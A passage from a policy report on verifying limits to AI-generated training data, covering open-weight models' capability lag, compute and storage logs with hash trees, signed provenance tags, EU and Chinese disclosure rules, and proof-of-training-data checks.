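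## Open-weight models, where no provider sees the output

The identity checks and usage records described so far depend on a company that runs the model and bills for its answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without such a company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to detect misuse, control who has access or withdraw the model. They also never see most of the output, so they would have nothing to report if somebody with enough chips generated a trillion tokens of training data.

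### Three ways to run an open model

Hosted models are the easiest case for an authority. A hosting company such as Together or Fireworks runs the open model on its own service and charges per token, so it knows the accounts, dates and token counts, just as Anthropic does for Claude. Some hosts promise to delete prompts and answers, but they still need the token counts for billing. However, many hosts sell the same model, so a customer can split a job among ten of them and get the same dataset as from one.

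In the second case, the customer rents chips and installs the model on them. The rental company knows who paid, how many chips they used and for how long, but it may not know which model ran. Suppose a customer rents 64 H100s for 30 days. At the speeds given earlier, that is enough to generate about 10 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B or 460 billion with DeepSeek-R1. The invoice would look the same for either model or for a training run.

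In the third case, the customer owns the chips. Outsiders can find at most a purchase record, perhaps an export licence, and an electricity bill. Sixteen H100s draw roughly 20 kilowatts, which wouldn't stand out in an office building's electricity use.

| Case | Record that survives | Who holds it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted open model | Accounts, dates, model, tokens | Hosting company | The customer's use of other hosts |
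| Rented chips | Customer, number of chips, hours | Rental company | Model and tokens, unless the customer logs them |
| Owned chips | Chip purchases, electricity use | Seller, power company | Nearly everything about the job |

The third case is getting easier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best AI performance of no more than a year earlier. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a second, which is fairly optimistic for long answers, such a card would pass 10 billion tokens in about four months.

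### How far behind the open models are

This matters because open models appear to be months, rather than years, behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on an index of many benchmarks and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier estimate covering 2023 to October 2025. The test favored open models, since they only had to win in 5% of resampled comparisons. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher raised the average lag to six months.

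Epoch AI thinks even this may understate the gap, because closed labs don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests. Developers of open models plausibly tune them more aggressively for public tests. A change to the index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) supports the point about private tests. In October the company rebuilt the index so that 60% of it relied on private test sets or held-out answers, and the gap between the best closed and open models widened from 3 points to 12.

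The open model in that comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it still led the open models on 3 December. On a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, a closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

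The gap on hacking tasks may be a little larger. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The lag for open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models.

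For generating training data, open models' average lag behind closed models matters less than the gap in the skill someone wants to teach. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on a set of very hard academic questions, where the best closed model scored 68%. But on a test of work in a computer terminal, it scored 67%, the highest of any model, open or closed. Someone collecting examples of terminal work might not need a closed model to generate them.

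Measuring the lag in months also assumes that both groups keep improving. If an agreement froze large training runs, the open models might never catch up, and the gap in capability would become more informative than the lag in months. Epoch AI estimates that gap at 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### What people have already made with open teachers

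Several groups have published large datasets that open models wrote.

| Dataset | Size | Main teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia (Hugging Face, 2024) | 25 billion tokens of textbooks, stories and articles | Mixtral 8x7B |
| Nemotron-CC (Nvidia, 2024) | 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly rewritten web pages | Mistral NeMo 12B |
| OpenThoughts3 (2025) | 1.2 million worked answers in mathematics, code and science | QwQ-32B |
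| Nemotron Post-Training Dataset v1 (Nvidia, 2025) | About 26 million examples | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version |

The publishers of these datasets name the teacher models, so honest producers can evidently supply that part of a declaration. But anyone can download the datasets and train on them without running a generation job. The synthetic part of Nemotron-CC alone is 190 times the 10-billion-token threshold, and thousands of people may have copies, so an inspector who finds one beside a training cluster learns very little.

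OpenThoughts also compared teacher models and found that QwQ-32B produced better training data than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on the benchmarks. This is a problem for the earlier suggestion of weighting tokens by the teacher's benchmark score, because QwQ-32B's tokens would get the lower weight.

### Moving the duty to report

If the model's developer can't report, the data centre could confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long, and the authority could compare this with the customer's own declaration. If someone declared only 10 million tokens after using 64 chips for a month, the authority could reject the declaration or ask what else the chips were doing. For large jobs, this seems the most useful of the available responses.

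It works badly for small ones. At the speed per chip that LMSYS measured for DeepSeek-R1, 16 H100s would reach 10 billion tokens in under three days. LMSYS got that speed partly by spreading the model over 96 chips, but even at a tenth of it the job would take less than a month. Baker and colleagues also propose whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which need no usage log, but they say the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A job on 16 chips might need only two people.

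Licences are another possible way to get users to report output, because even a free model usually comes with terms. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned using the models' output to improve other large language models. With Llama 3.1, Meta allowed this but required developers who distribute a resulting model to start its name with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed distillation. A future licence could require users to declare large generation jobs, and reputable companies would probably comply.

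Licence conditions would be hard to enforce. The developer would have to discover the job, identify the user and sue, possibly in a country whose government ordered the work. Someone who receives the dataset second-hand may never have agreed to the licence. Developers also can't add conditions to copies they have already released under a permissive licence, so new conditions wouldn't apply to the released copies of R1.

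Whoever trains on the text could also disclose it, as the EU already requires in some cases. This would cover all three kinds of hosting, as well as downloaded datasets. But the disclosure would come after the stockpile exists, and a dishonest trainer can leave things out. Honest trainers may also struggle to give a full account if their data passed through several people or organizations and several models.

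### Limiting future releases

The remaining option is to restrict which weights developers publish. China is the country to watch, since its companies make many of the leading open models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights and other core technology of its most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would be covered if it met any one of three tests:

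- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the second test more narrowly, as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, but four had reached 2 trillion parameters.

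The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption encourages companies to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft appeared, though the draft may not have influenced the timing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal on 3 December. A temporary duty to register exports is already in force, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that its scope is unsettled. It is unclear whether the duty covers putting weights online.

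Some companies have become more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of theirs. Customers have to use the new Qwen through a provider, so there is again a log of their usage. But people can still run a model with weaker hacking abilities on a private machine and generate training data, such as excellent mathematics solutions, without a provider logging it.

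One country's rule wouldn't be enough, because companies in different countries release open weights. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, and the French company Mistral released Large 4's in early November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly didn't cover open ones as of August (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Even a worldwide ban would leave existing copies in circulation, so an agreement would have to treat today's best open models as permanently available teacher models.

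### Can an open teacher produce anything new?

A defender of leaving open models alone could reply that the gap is limited. Everyone has access to the teacher model, so its outputs give nobody a special advantage, and a student that imitates them will at best come close to a model that is already public. This is why the illustrative weighting assigned 1 to open-model output.

For raw imitation, that seems roughly right. Kimi K3 may even be an example involving closed teacher models. It trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on difficult hacking tasks, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. But this evidence is weak because training with less compute could produce the same gap.

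The argument is much weaker when a program can check the answers. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 70 attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) reports this effect for an open DeepSeek model on real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. A filtered dataset would keep only the working fixes.

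Low prices make this practical. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token hacking run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so 70 attempts with the open model cost about as much as one with the closed model.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model further. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding answers that passed automatic checks, without worked solutions from a teacher, and its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The MIRI draft would count that process as training, but would not count saving the successful attempts for another model.

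A serious counterargument comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025), which gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem. With that many attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained by reinforcement learning. The training may mostly make rare successes common. If so, there is still a bound, but it is the best of several hundred attempts, which is far above what the public model normally does. It is also unclear whether the bound holds if someone repeats the process with harder problems each time.

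A model trained on another model's output sometimes outperforms that model. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, largely on synthetic data, much of it from GPT-4o. Phi-4 scored 56% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against GPT-4o's 51%, but did far worse on a test of factual recall. Its training data also included carefully selected human text, so GPT-4o's output doesn't explain the whole result. Still, a fixed weight of 1 looks too low for open-model output that has passed a checker.

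The filtered sets can also be small. Suppose an open model attempts 10,000 problems 70 times each, writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, and succeeds one time in twenty. It writes 7 billion tokens in total, which is below the suggested threshold, and about 350 million of them belong to correct solutions. Training an 8-billion-parameter model once on those 350 million tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/600 of the level at which the MIRI draft begins monitoring.

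## Logging where generated data is stored

A declaration gives a dataset's initial size but not where the data goes afterwards. A storage log would track where the data is kept, with a new entry whenever someone saves, copies, hands over or deletes it.

### What the entries contain

The 100-billion-token job used as an example earlier fills 213 gigabytes. Its log might begin like this:

| Entry | Event | Fingerprint | Size | Job | Custodian | Site |
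|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Created, 3 March | 7c1e… | 213 GB | 0412 | The company | Oslo |
| 2 | Copied, 10 March | 7c1e… | 213 GB | 0412 | The company | Dublin |
| 3 | Copy sent to a partner, 2 April | 7c1e… | 213 GB | 0412 | The partner | Toronto |
| 4 | Deleted, 9 May | 7c1e… | 213 GB | 0412 | The company | Oslo |

The fingerprint is the dataset's hash, and the job number links to the declaration, which names the model. The custodian is whoever controls that copy. After entry 4, the log lists two remaining copies, in Dublin and Toronto. The partner would record the same transfer in its own log.

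A large dataset usually has many files. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design for confidential audits, has the data holder hash every file, put the hashes in a list, and sign both the list and its hash. If a file doesn't match the list, the audit stops. The log could use the hash of such a list as the dataset's fingerprint.

Cloud storage services often keep several physical copies of a file in case a drive fails. Logging every copy would make the useful entries hard to find, so one entry per site is probably enough.

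### Making old entries hard to change

If the company kept these entries in a spreadsheet, it could remove entry 3 the day before an inspection. A hash tree would expose the change. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a log that uses a hash tree to record the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity, and notes that the method works for any data.

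With four entries, the company builds the tree in three steps, where H stands for the hash function:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It hashes these in pairs: *ab = H(a, b)* and *cd = H(c, d)*.
3. It hashes the two results together: *root = H(ab, cd)*.

The company sends only the root to the authority. With a common hash function, that is 32 bytes. (Laurie and colleagues add a different prefix when hashing entries and pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

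Suppose an inspector later wants to confirm that the Toronto transfer is in the log. The company shows her entry 3, along with *d* and *ab*. She hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and combines *ab* with *cd*. If the result matches the root that the authority holds, the entry was in the log when the company sent that root. She can check this without seeing the other three entries. The check requires little data even as the log grows, since a tree of a million entries requires at most 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

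She can also check that the company hasn't rewritten old entries. If the authority received a root after entry 3, that root was *H(ab, c)*. The company now gives her *ab*, *c* and *d*. She uses these to recompute both the old root and the new one, *H(ab, cd)*. If the company had since changed the Dublin entry, *b* and therefore *ab* would be different, and the new *ab* wouldn't produce the old root.

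This doesn't stop the company from keeping two logs. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can defeat the checks by showing different people different versions of the log. Under a treaty, a company could give one root to its own government and another to foreign inspectors. The simplest remedy is to publish the roots, or at least to send each one to several governments and have them compare what they receive.

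The website logs already work on a large scale, with billions of certificates. They work partly because browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject most certificates that lack proof of logging, which gives the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log them. There is no similar incentive to log generated text, because a training program runs just as well on an unlogged file. An agreement could create one by requiring monitored training runs to use only logged data, but that wouldn't affect hidden runs.

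Cloud companies also sell audit logs that record who read, copied or deleted a stored file. These could supply many of the entries automatically. But they only cover actions inside the cloud service, so they don't record what happens to a file after someone downloads it.

### Why the sums work for plutonium but not for files

Nuclear operators keep similar records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It expects each site's ledger to show every change in stock, so that an inspector can calculate how much should be there on any date. A correction must identify the entry it corrects. The inspector then compares the ledger with what is physically present:

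*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock*

If a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If inspectors find 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

For sealed items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA says that the difference between the records and the count should be zero and that anything else needs investigating. For powders and liquids, some difference is normal because measurements are imprecise. At plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, the expected uncertainty is 1%. On a balance of 800 kg, that is 8 kg, the amount that the IAEA treats as significant for making a bomb, so accounting alone could miss that much plutonium. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that nuclear safeguards also use seals and cameras.

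At first sight, files look easier to account for than nuclear material. In an IAEA example, the sender records 100 kg in a drum and the recipient measures 95 kg. That wouldn't happen with a dataset, because both sides can compare hashes.

But the problem noted earlier with the chemical balance applies here too, because copying data doesn't reduce the stock. Suppose the Oslo site starts with 500 gigabytes, adds the 213-gigabyte dataset and deletes 100 gigabytes of other data. It should hold 613 gigabytes. If an employee copies the dataset onto a portable drive and walks out with it, the site still holds 613 gigabytes, and the amount unaccounted for is zero. The same calculation can reveal a theft of plutonium only because the theft reduces the stock.

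In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show convincingly that nobody has copied a dataset. They trace this to a general problem in verification: a state can easily show that something exists but has great difficulty showing that something doesn't. Inspectors therefore concentrate on declared sites and search separately for anything undeclared.

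They also discuss a rough equivalent of the seals and cameras, a "digital perimeter" around a data centre that lets no data out unnoticed. In one version, special hardware uses two keys, one held by the company and one by the verifier, to encrypt everything that leaves. A stolen copy would then be useless to anyone without both keys, so the number of copies would matter much less. This could work for a company's own training data, but not for answers to customers, who need to read them. Harack and colleagues also caution that someone could hide data in details that look like noise, such as the last digits of a timestamp.

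### Why nobody can prove a deletion

Entry 4 records that the company deleted the Oslo copy. An inspector who searches the Oslo drives and finds nothing learns only that the file isn't on those drives. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that copying ordinary data leaves no detectable sign, so a server can't prove that it kept no secret backup.

An inspector can check that data has been erased from a single drive, but this doesn't rule out copies on other drives. If the drive holds exactly 1 terabyte, she can fill it with 1 terabyte of random data and read it all back, which leaves no room for the old contents. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes such proofs as limited because they depend on a known bound on the device's memory.

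Like plutonium, and unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) develops schemes in which the holder of an encrypted message measures its quantum states in a way that destroys the message. The measurement results serve as a certificate of deletion, and the message stays secret even if the decryption key leaks later.

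Their most efficient version needs only slightly more than one quantum bit per bit of a long message, but the example dataset would still take about 1.7 trillion quantum bits. The main problem, which better hardware wouldn't solve, is that a company that generated the text itself has had it in ordinary form from the start and could have copied it before any quantum encryption. The certificate is useful when the holder couldn't read the message before deleting it, for instance when a customer leaves encrypted data with a storage company.

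### What the log is still good for

A false entry can be discovered years later. Suppose a company logs that it deleted every copy of a dataset in 2027, and an inspector finds a copy beside a training cluster in 2029. If the copy's hash matches the one in the log, the company has to explain the discrepancy. A whistleblower could also expose the lie by leaking a single file, if the authority has the hashes of individual files. The company could have avoided this risk by never logging the dataset, but then it would have had to hide the generation job as well.

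Inspectors can also check that declared copies are stored where the log lists them. *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020) tests a method in which a server proves that it still holds a file without sending it. Checking a 1-terabyte file took less than five minutes, cost about 8 US cents and transferred under 6 megabytes. At that rate, checking the example dataset would cost about 2 cents. The check would show whether the company had lost or replaced the file, but not whether it had made another copy.

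Random checks work well against widespread false reporting. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. But a hidden stockpile might involve only one false record, and in a log of a million records, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. Checking all the largest datasets and sampling the rest would be better. Neither approach finds a dataset that the company never logged.

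The most useful check might be to compare the log with the amount of text generated. Copying text takes almost no computing power, but generating it takes chips and time. If a developer reports generating 300 billion tokens of data in a year and its log accounts for 240 billion, an inspector can ask about the other 60 billion. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that the more of its limited computing power a state can account for, the less it can have used in secret.

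The company will probably say it discarded the rest, which may well be true because filtering often removes most of a dataset. Requiring developers to keep rejected text for a few weeks would partly address this problem by letting inspectors test a sample. If the sample did fail the filter, a secret copy of the rejected text would be much less useful.

Even a small percentage gap can involve many tokens. At the daily rate given earlier, DeepSeek's service would generate about 5 trillion tokens a month. One per cent of that is 50 billion, five times the suggested yearly threshold.

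### Text that leaves, disappears or changes

Most of DeepSeek's output presumably went straight to customers. The provider can log the delivery, but it can't know what a customer does with the text afterwards. Customers would have to keep the storage log themselves, which would be excessive for most of them. An online shop shouldn't have to record every server that holds its translated product descriptions. Like the full declaration, the log could be required only of large customers who keep output for training.

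Many model answers are not stored for long. A log could record only the total amount of this text, but then nobody could check the total against the text itself. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the company be required to store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. They consider the storage cost a negligible part of the cost of running a data centre. For generated text, however, this rule would require every provider to build a stockpile of model output, even under an agreement meant to address the risks of such stockpiles.

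Baker and colleagues suggest ways to store less. A company could delete usage records after a few days if inspectors find no discrepancies, or keep only the records whose hashes fall in a certain range, which amounts to a random sample. Inspectors should probably announce the range only after the company has committed to the hashes. Otherwise the company could keep changing words in an answer it didn't want to store until the hash fell outside the range. Deleting records after a few days would keep the compulsory stockpile small, but nobody could then compare those records with a training set from two years later.

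The last difficulty is that datasets rarely stay the same. Engineers remove duplicates, shuffle the order and convert files to other formats, and each step changes the hash. To keep the log accurate, a company would need to add a new entry after every change, including the hash of the previous version. A company that wanted to hide its use of a file could change the hash by adding a single space, then claim that it had never seen the file before.

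If each answer were hashed separately, the answers would still match after the dataset was shuffled or shortened. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the example dataset contains 50 million answers, and their hashes would take up 1.6 gigabytes, less than 1% of the dataset's size. A program could ignore spacing and capital letters before hashing, so changing them wouldn't prevent a match, but it couldn't recognise answers that another model had rephrased. Rephrasing all 100 billion tokens would be a large generation job, but a small open model could do it on privately owned chips.

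## Signed provenance tags on generated datasets

A provenance tag is copied along with the dataset, so it reaches people who may never see the storage log, which stays with whoever keeps it. Providers could make a tag with standard software at almost no cost.

### Making a tag

Suppose a customer orders the 100-billion-token job used as an example earlier, and the provider delivers it as 50 million answers.

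1. The provider hashes every answer, puts the hashes in a list, and hashes the list to get the dataset's fingerprint.
2. It writes a manifest, a short file of facts about the dataset.
3. It signs the manifest with its secret key.
4. It sends the customer the dataset, the list, the manifest and the signature.

The manifest might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 7c1e… |
| Model | Name and exact version |
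| Dates | 1 February to 3 March 2027 |
| Customer | Company registration number |
| Volume | 100 billion output tokens in 50 million answers |
| Permitted use | Testing only |
| Declaration | Job 0412 |

Anyone who receives the dataset can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature with the provider's public key. If the customer changes "testing only" to "training", the signature no longer matches the manifest. If the customer attaches the tag to a different dataset, the recomputed fingerprint doesn't match the one in the tag.

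The recipient also needs to know that the public key belongs to the provider, since a forger could create a new key and label it with the provider's name. The national authority could keep a register of providers' keys for recipients to check. Someone who steals a provider's key could still sign tags and backdate them. If providers sent the authority the hash of each manifest on the day they signed it, the authority could spot a backdated tag because it would never have received the matching hash.

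Many customers assemble a dataset themselves by sending requests for weeks and keeping some of the answers. The provider never sees the resulting collection, so it would have to sign each answer on delivery. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so 50 million of them come to 3.2 gigabytes, less than 2% of the dataset's size. The customer would write the manifest for the whole collection and attach the provider's signatures as evidence.

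### Filtering, merging and translating

Changing a dataset changes its fingerprint, so the old tag no longer matches. Whoever makes the change should sign a new tag that includes the old one, describes the change, and states how much text the dataset contained before and after.

Filtering causes little trouble. If the customer keeps 5 million of the 50 million answers without editing them, the hashes of those answers are still on the provider's list, and a recipient can confirm where they came from. The new tag should still give 100 billion tokens as the amount generated, because the selection makes the remaining 10 billion valuable.

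Next, the customer merges those 10 billion tokens with 90 billion tokens of human-written text. The new tag should list both sources and their sizes, so the generated part still counts in full towards any threshold. A recipient can check the generated part as before, but the human-written part is harder to check because usually nobody has signed it.

If the customer uses a small open-weight model to translate the answers into Chinese, none of the new text will match the provider's list of hashes. Under a carelessly written rule, the new tag would list the small model as the only author, and the dataset's weight per token could fall from 100 to 1, using the illustrative weights suggested earlier. The tag should therefore name both models and keep the higher weight. To check it, a recipient would need the original text to compare with a sample of the translations.

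### False tags and missing tags

A signature prevents outsiders from forging a provider's tag, but the provider can still lie in the tag. A provider could generate a dataset with its best model, name a weaker one in the manifest, and sign it, and the signature would still be valid.

A similar problem occurred with Nikon's Z6III camera, which can sign photographs to show that they are genuine. In September 2025 a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could produce a valid signature on an image the camera hadn't taken, without anyone breaking the cryptography. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates.

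A signature on a false tag is still useful evidence, because the provider can't later deny having made the claim. But an inspector needs another way to discover that the claim is false, such as rerunning the named model on the same prompts.

Removing a tag is even easier than putting false information in one. The customer deletes the manifest and the signatures, and the text is just as useful for training. A watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the wording itself, is harder to remove. A missing tag is also weak evidence of cheating, because tags are also absent from human-written text, text that is older than the tagging scheme, and text that someone generated privately with an open-weight model.

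### What existing schemes record

Several organisations and governments already have tagging or disclosure schemes, although none of them designed its scheme to track stockpiles of training data.

| Scheme | What it records | What a generation tag would still need |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA Content Credentials | The tool that made a file, later edits, and the files that went into it | Customer, volume, permitted use |
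| Data and Trust Alliance standards | A dataset's issuer, source, dates, method of creation and permitted use | A signature from the model's provider |
| China's labelling measures | That AI generated the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number | Model, customer, volume |
| EU marking duty | That AI generated or altered the content | Nearly everything else |
| EU training-data summary | Whether a model trained on synthetic data, and which models generated it | The amount of synthetic data, and a link to actual files |

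The standard from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is technically the closest to a signed dataset tag. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded the coalition in 2021, mainly to show where images and videos come from. Its manifests are signed, contain a hash of the file, and list the source files as "ingredients", as a tag on a merged dataset would need to do. But social media sites often strip the manifests from pictures when users upload them, and screenshots don't carry them.

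The Data and Trust Alliance is a group of large companies that wanted to know more about the datasets they buy. Its standards are voluntary and rely on the supplier to describe the data honestly.

China's AI labeling measures have been in force since 1 September 2025. Public AI services must put a visible label on much of their output and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and the measures ban people from maliciously removing or forging the labels. A provider may leave out the visible label at a customer's request if it keeps a record for at least six months. That record resembles a small generation log, but someone could easily keep a stockpile of output until after the record is deleted.

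### Why the EU marking duty misses training data

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026), the duty began on 2 August 2026, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another.

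The duty is meant to stop AI content from deceiving people. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) therefore excludes content that people aren't meant to read or act on, including a model's intermediate reasoning, source code, and output that passes between machines without anyone seeing it. Reed Smith adds AI translations to the list.

These exclusions would seriously weaken a generation agreement, because reasoning and code are among the most useful kinds of training data, and a company can send them straight from the model to a training program. Even where the duty applies, the mark only has to show that AI produced the content. The European Commission says providers don't have to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed.

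### The EU training-data summary

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which is closer to what an agreement would need. The duty has applied to new models, including open-weight ones, since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks whether the developer created synthetic data to train the model, or had someone else create it. If so, the developer names the models that generated the data and links to those models' summaries. A reader could in principle follow these links back from student to teacher, so no single summary has to list every ancestor. For models that aren't on the market, including the developer's own, a description is enough.

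The form has several gaps:

- It doesn't ask how much of the data is synthetic. Developers only choose one of three ranges for all their text, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.
- Developers list public datasets in another section and have to name only the large ones, meaning those above 3% of all the public data they used. If a developer used 15 trillion tokens of public text, it wouldn't have to name a synthetic dataset of 400 billion.
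- Private datasets from third parties need only a general description unless they are publicly known. Transcripts like those SenseTime allegedly bought from resellers might appear as "synthetic data", without the word "Claude".
- Using a model to "clean or enrich" data doesn't count. A developer might argue that this covers rewriting web pages, which is how Nvidia made much of Nemotron-CC.

The European Commission left some of this vague to protect trade secrets. The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it won't check whether particular content was in the training data.

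Early compliance was poor. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had reviewed five summaries and found none from the leading developers. In late August, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and hadn't joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

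By 2 December there were many more summaries. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, had found 80 and graded 64 of them, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives most of the big companies poor marks. AIAL had found no summaries for 46 other models that it believes need one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
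| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (Nvidia) | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

Phi-4, which Microsoft trained largely on synthetic data, has the worst result. The grades cover the whole summary, so they don't show how well Microsoft described the synthetic part. They also measure only how much companies disclosed, so a detailed summary could still be false. Apertus and other models from small teams show that a good summary is affordable, so cost is an unconvincing excuse for large companies. An agreement that relied on voluntary detail would probably get about as much from those companies as the EU has.

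### Making trainers show their tags

Honest companies have little reason to keep tags, and dishonest ones have a good reason to delete them, as long as everyone can train on untagged text. An agreement could change this by requiring anyone who runs a monitored training run to account for all the data. The trainer could show:

- a valid tag for generated text
- a record of the source for human-written text, such as the publisher or the web address and date
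- for older text, a fingerprint that somebody registered before the agreement began.

A dataset without a signed provenance tag would count as output from the most capable model available. This would make untagged datasets worth less, so buyers would ask for tags and sellers would keep them.

A cheat would probably remove the tag and call the text human-written. That would be difficult for 100 billion tokens of worked mathematics, because the trainer would have to name publishers or websites that had produced that much. Rewritten web pages would be easier to pass off as human-written. A company could also register its stockpile as old text just before the agreement began, but this would at least reveal the stockpile's size, which outsiders would not otherwise know.

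Honest trainers would also have trouble complying, because the web contains a lot of untagged model-written text, and a company that collects billions of pages can't reliably filter it out. The rule would need some tolerance for ordinary web collections, and cheats would try to exploit that tolerance. The rule also wouldn't reach training runs too small to monitor, like the 16-chip run in the earlier example.

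Even a strict rule is useless if a trainer can show inspectors a properly tagged dataset and then train on a different one.

### Checking which data a model trained on

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to catch this, which they call proof-of-training-data. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes with a random number to make a "seed". A public program turns the seed into the model's starting parameters and the order in which it will see the data.
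2. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Afterwards it gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
3. The verifier recomputes the seed. Changing a single character in the dataset would have produced a completely different order, so the trainer can't easily train on one dataset and later invent another that fits the same checkpoints.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the data declared for it.
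5. It retrains any suspicious stretch and compares the result with the trainer's checkpoint.

The fourth step uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Its prediction error, or loss, is slightly lower on that text than on similar text it has never seen:

*memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the declared text*

Suppose the loss is 3.10 on both the declared text and the unseen text before a stretch of training, so memorisation is zero. Afterwards the loss is 3.03 on the declared text and 3.08 on the unseen text, so memorisation has risen to 0.05. If the trainer had skipped the declared text, memorisation would not have jumped like this. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining.

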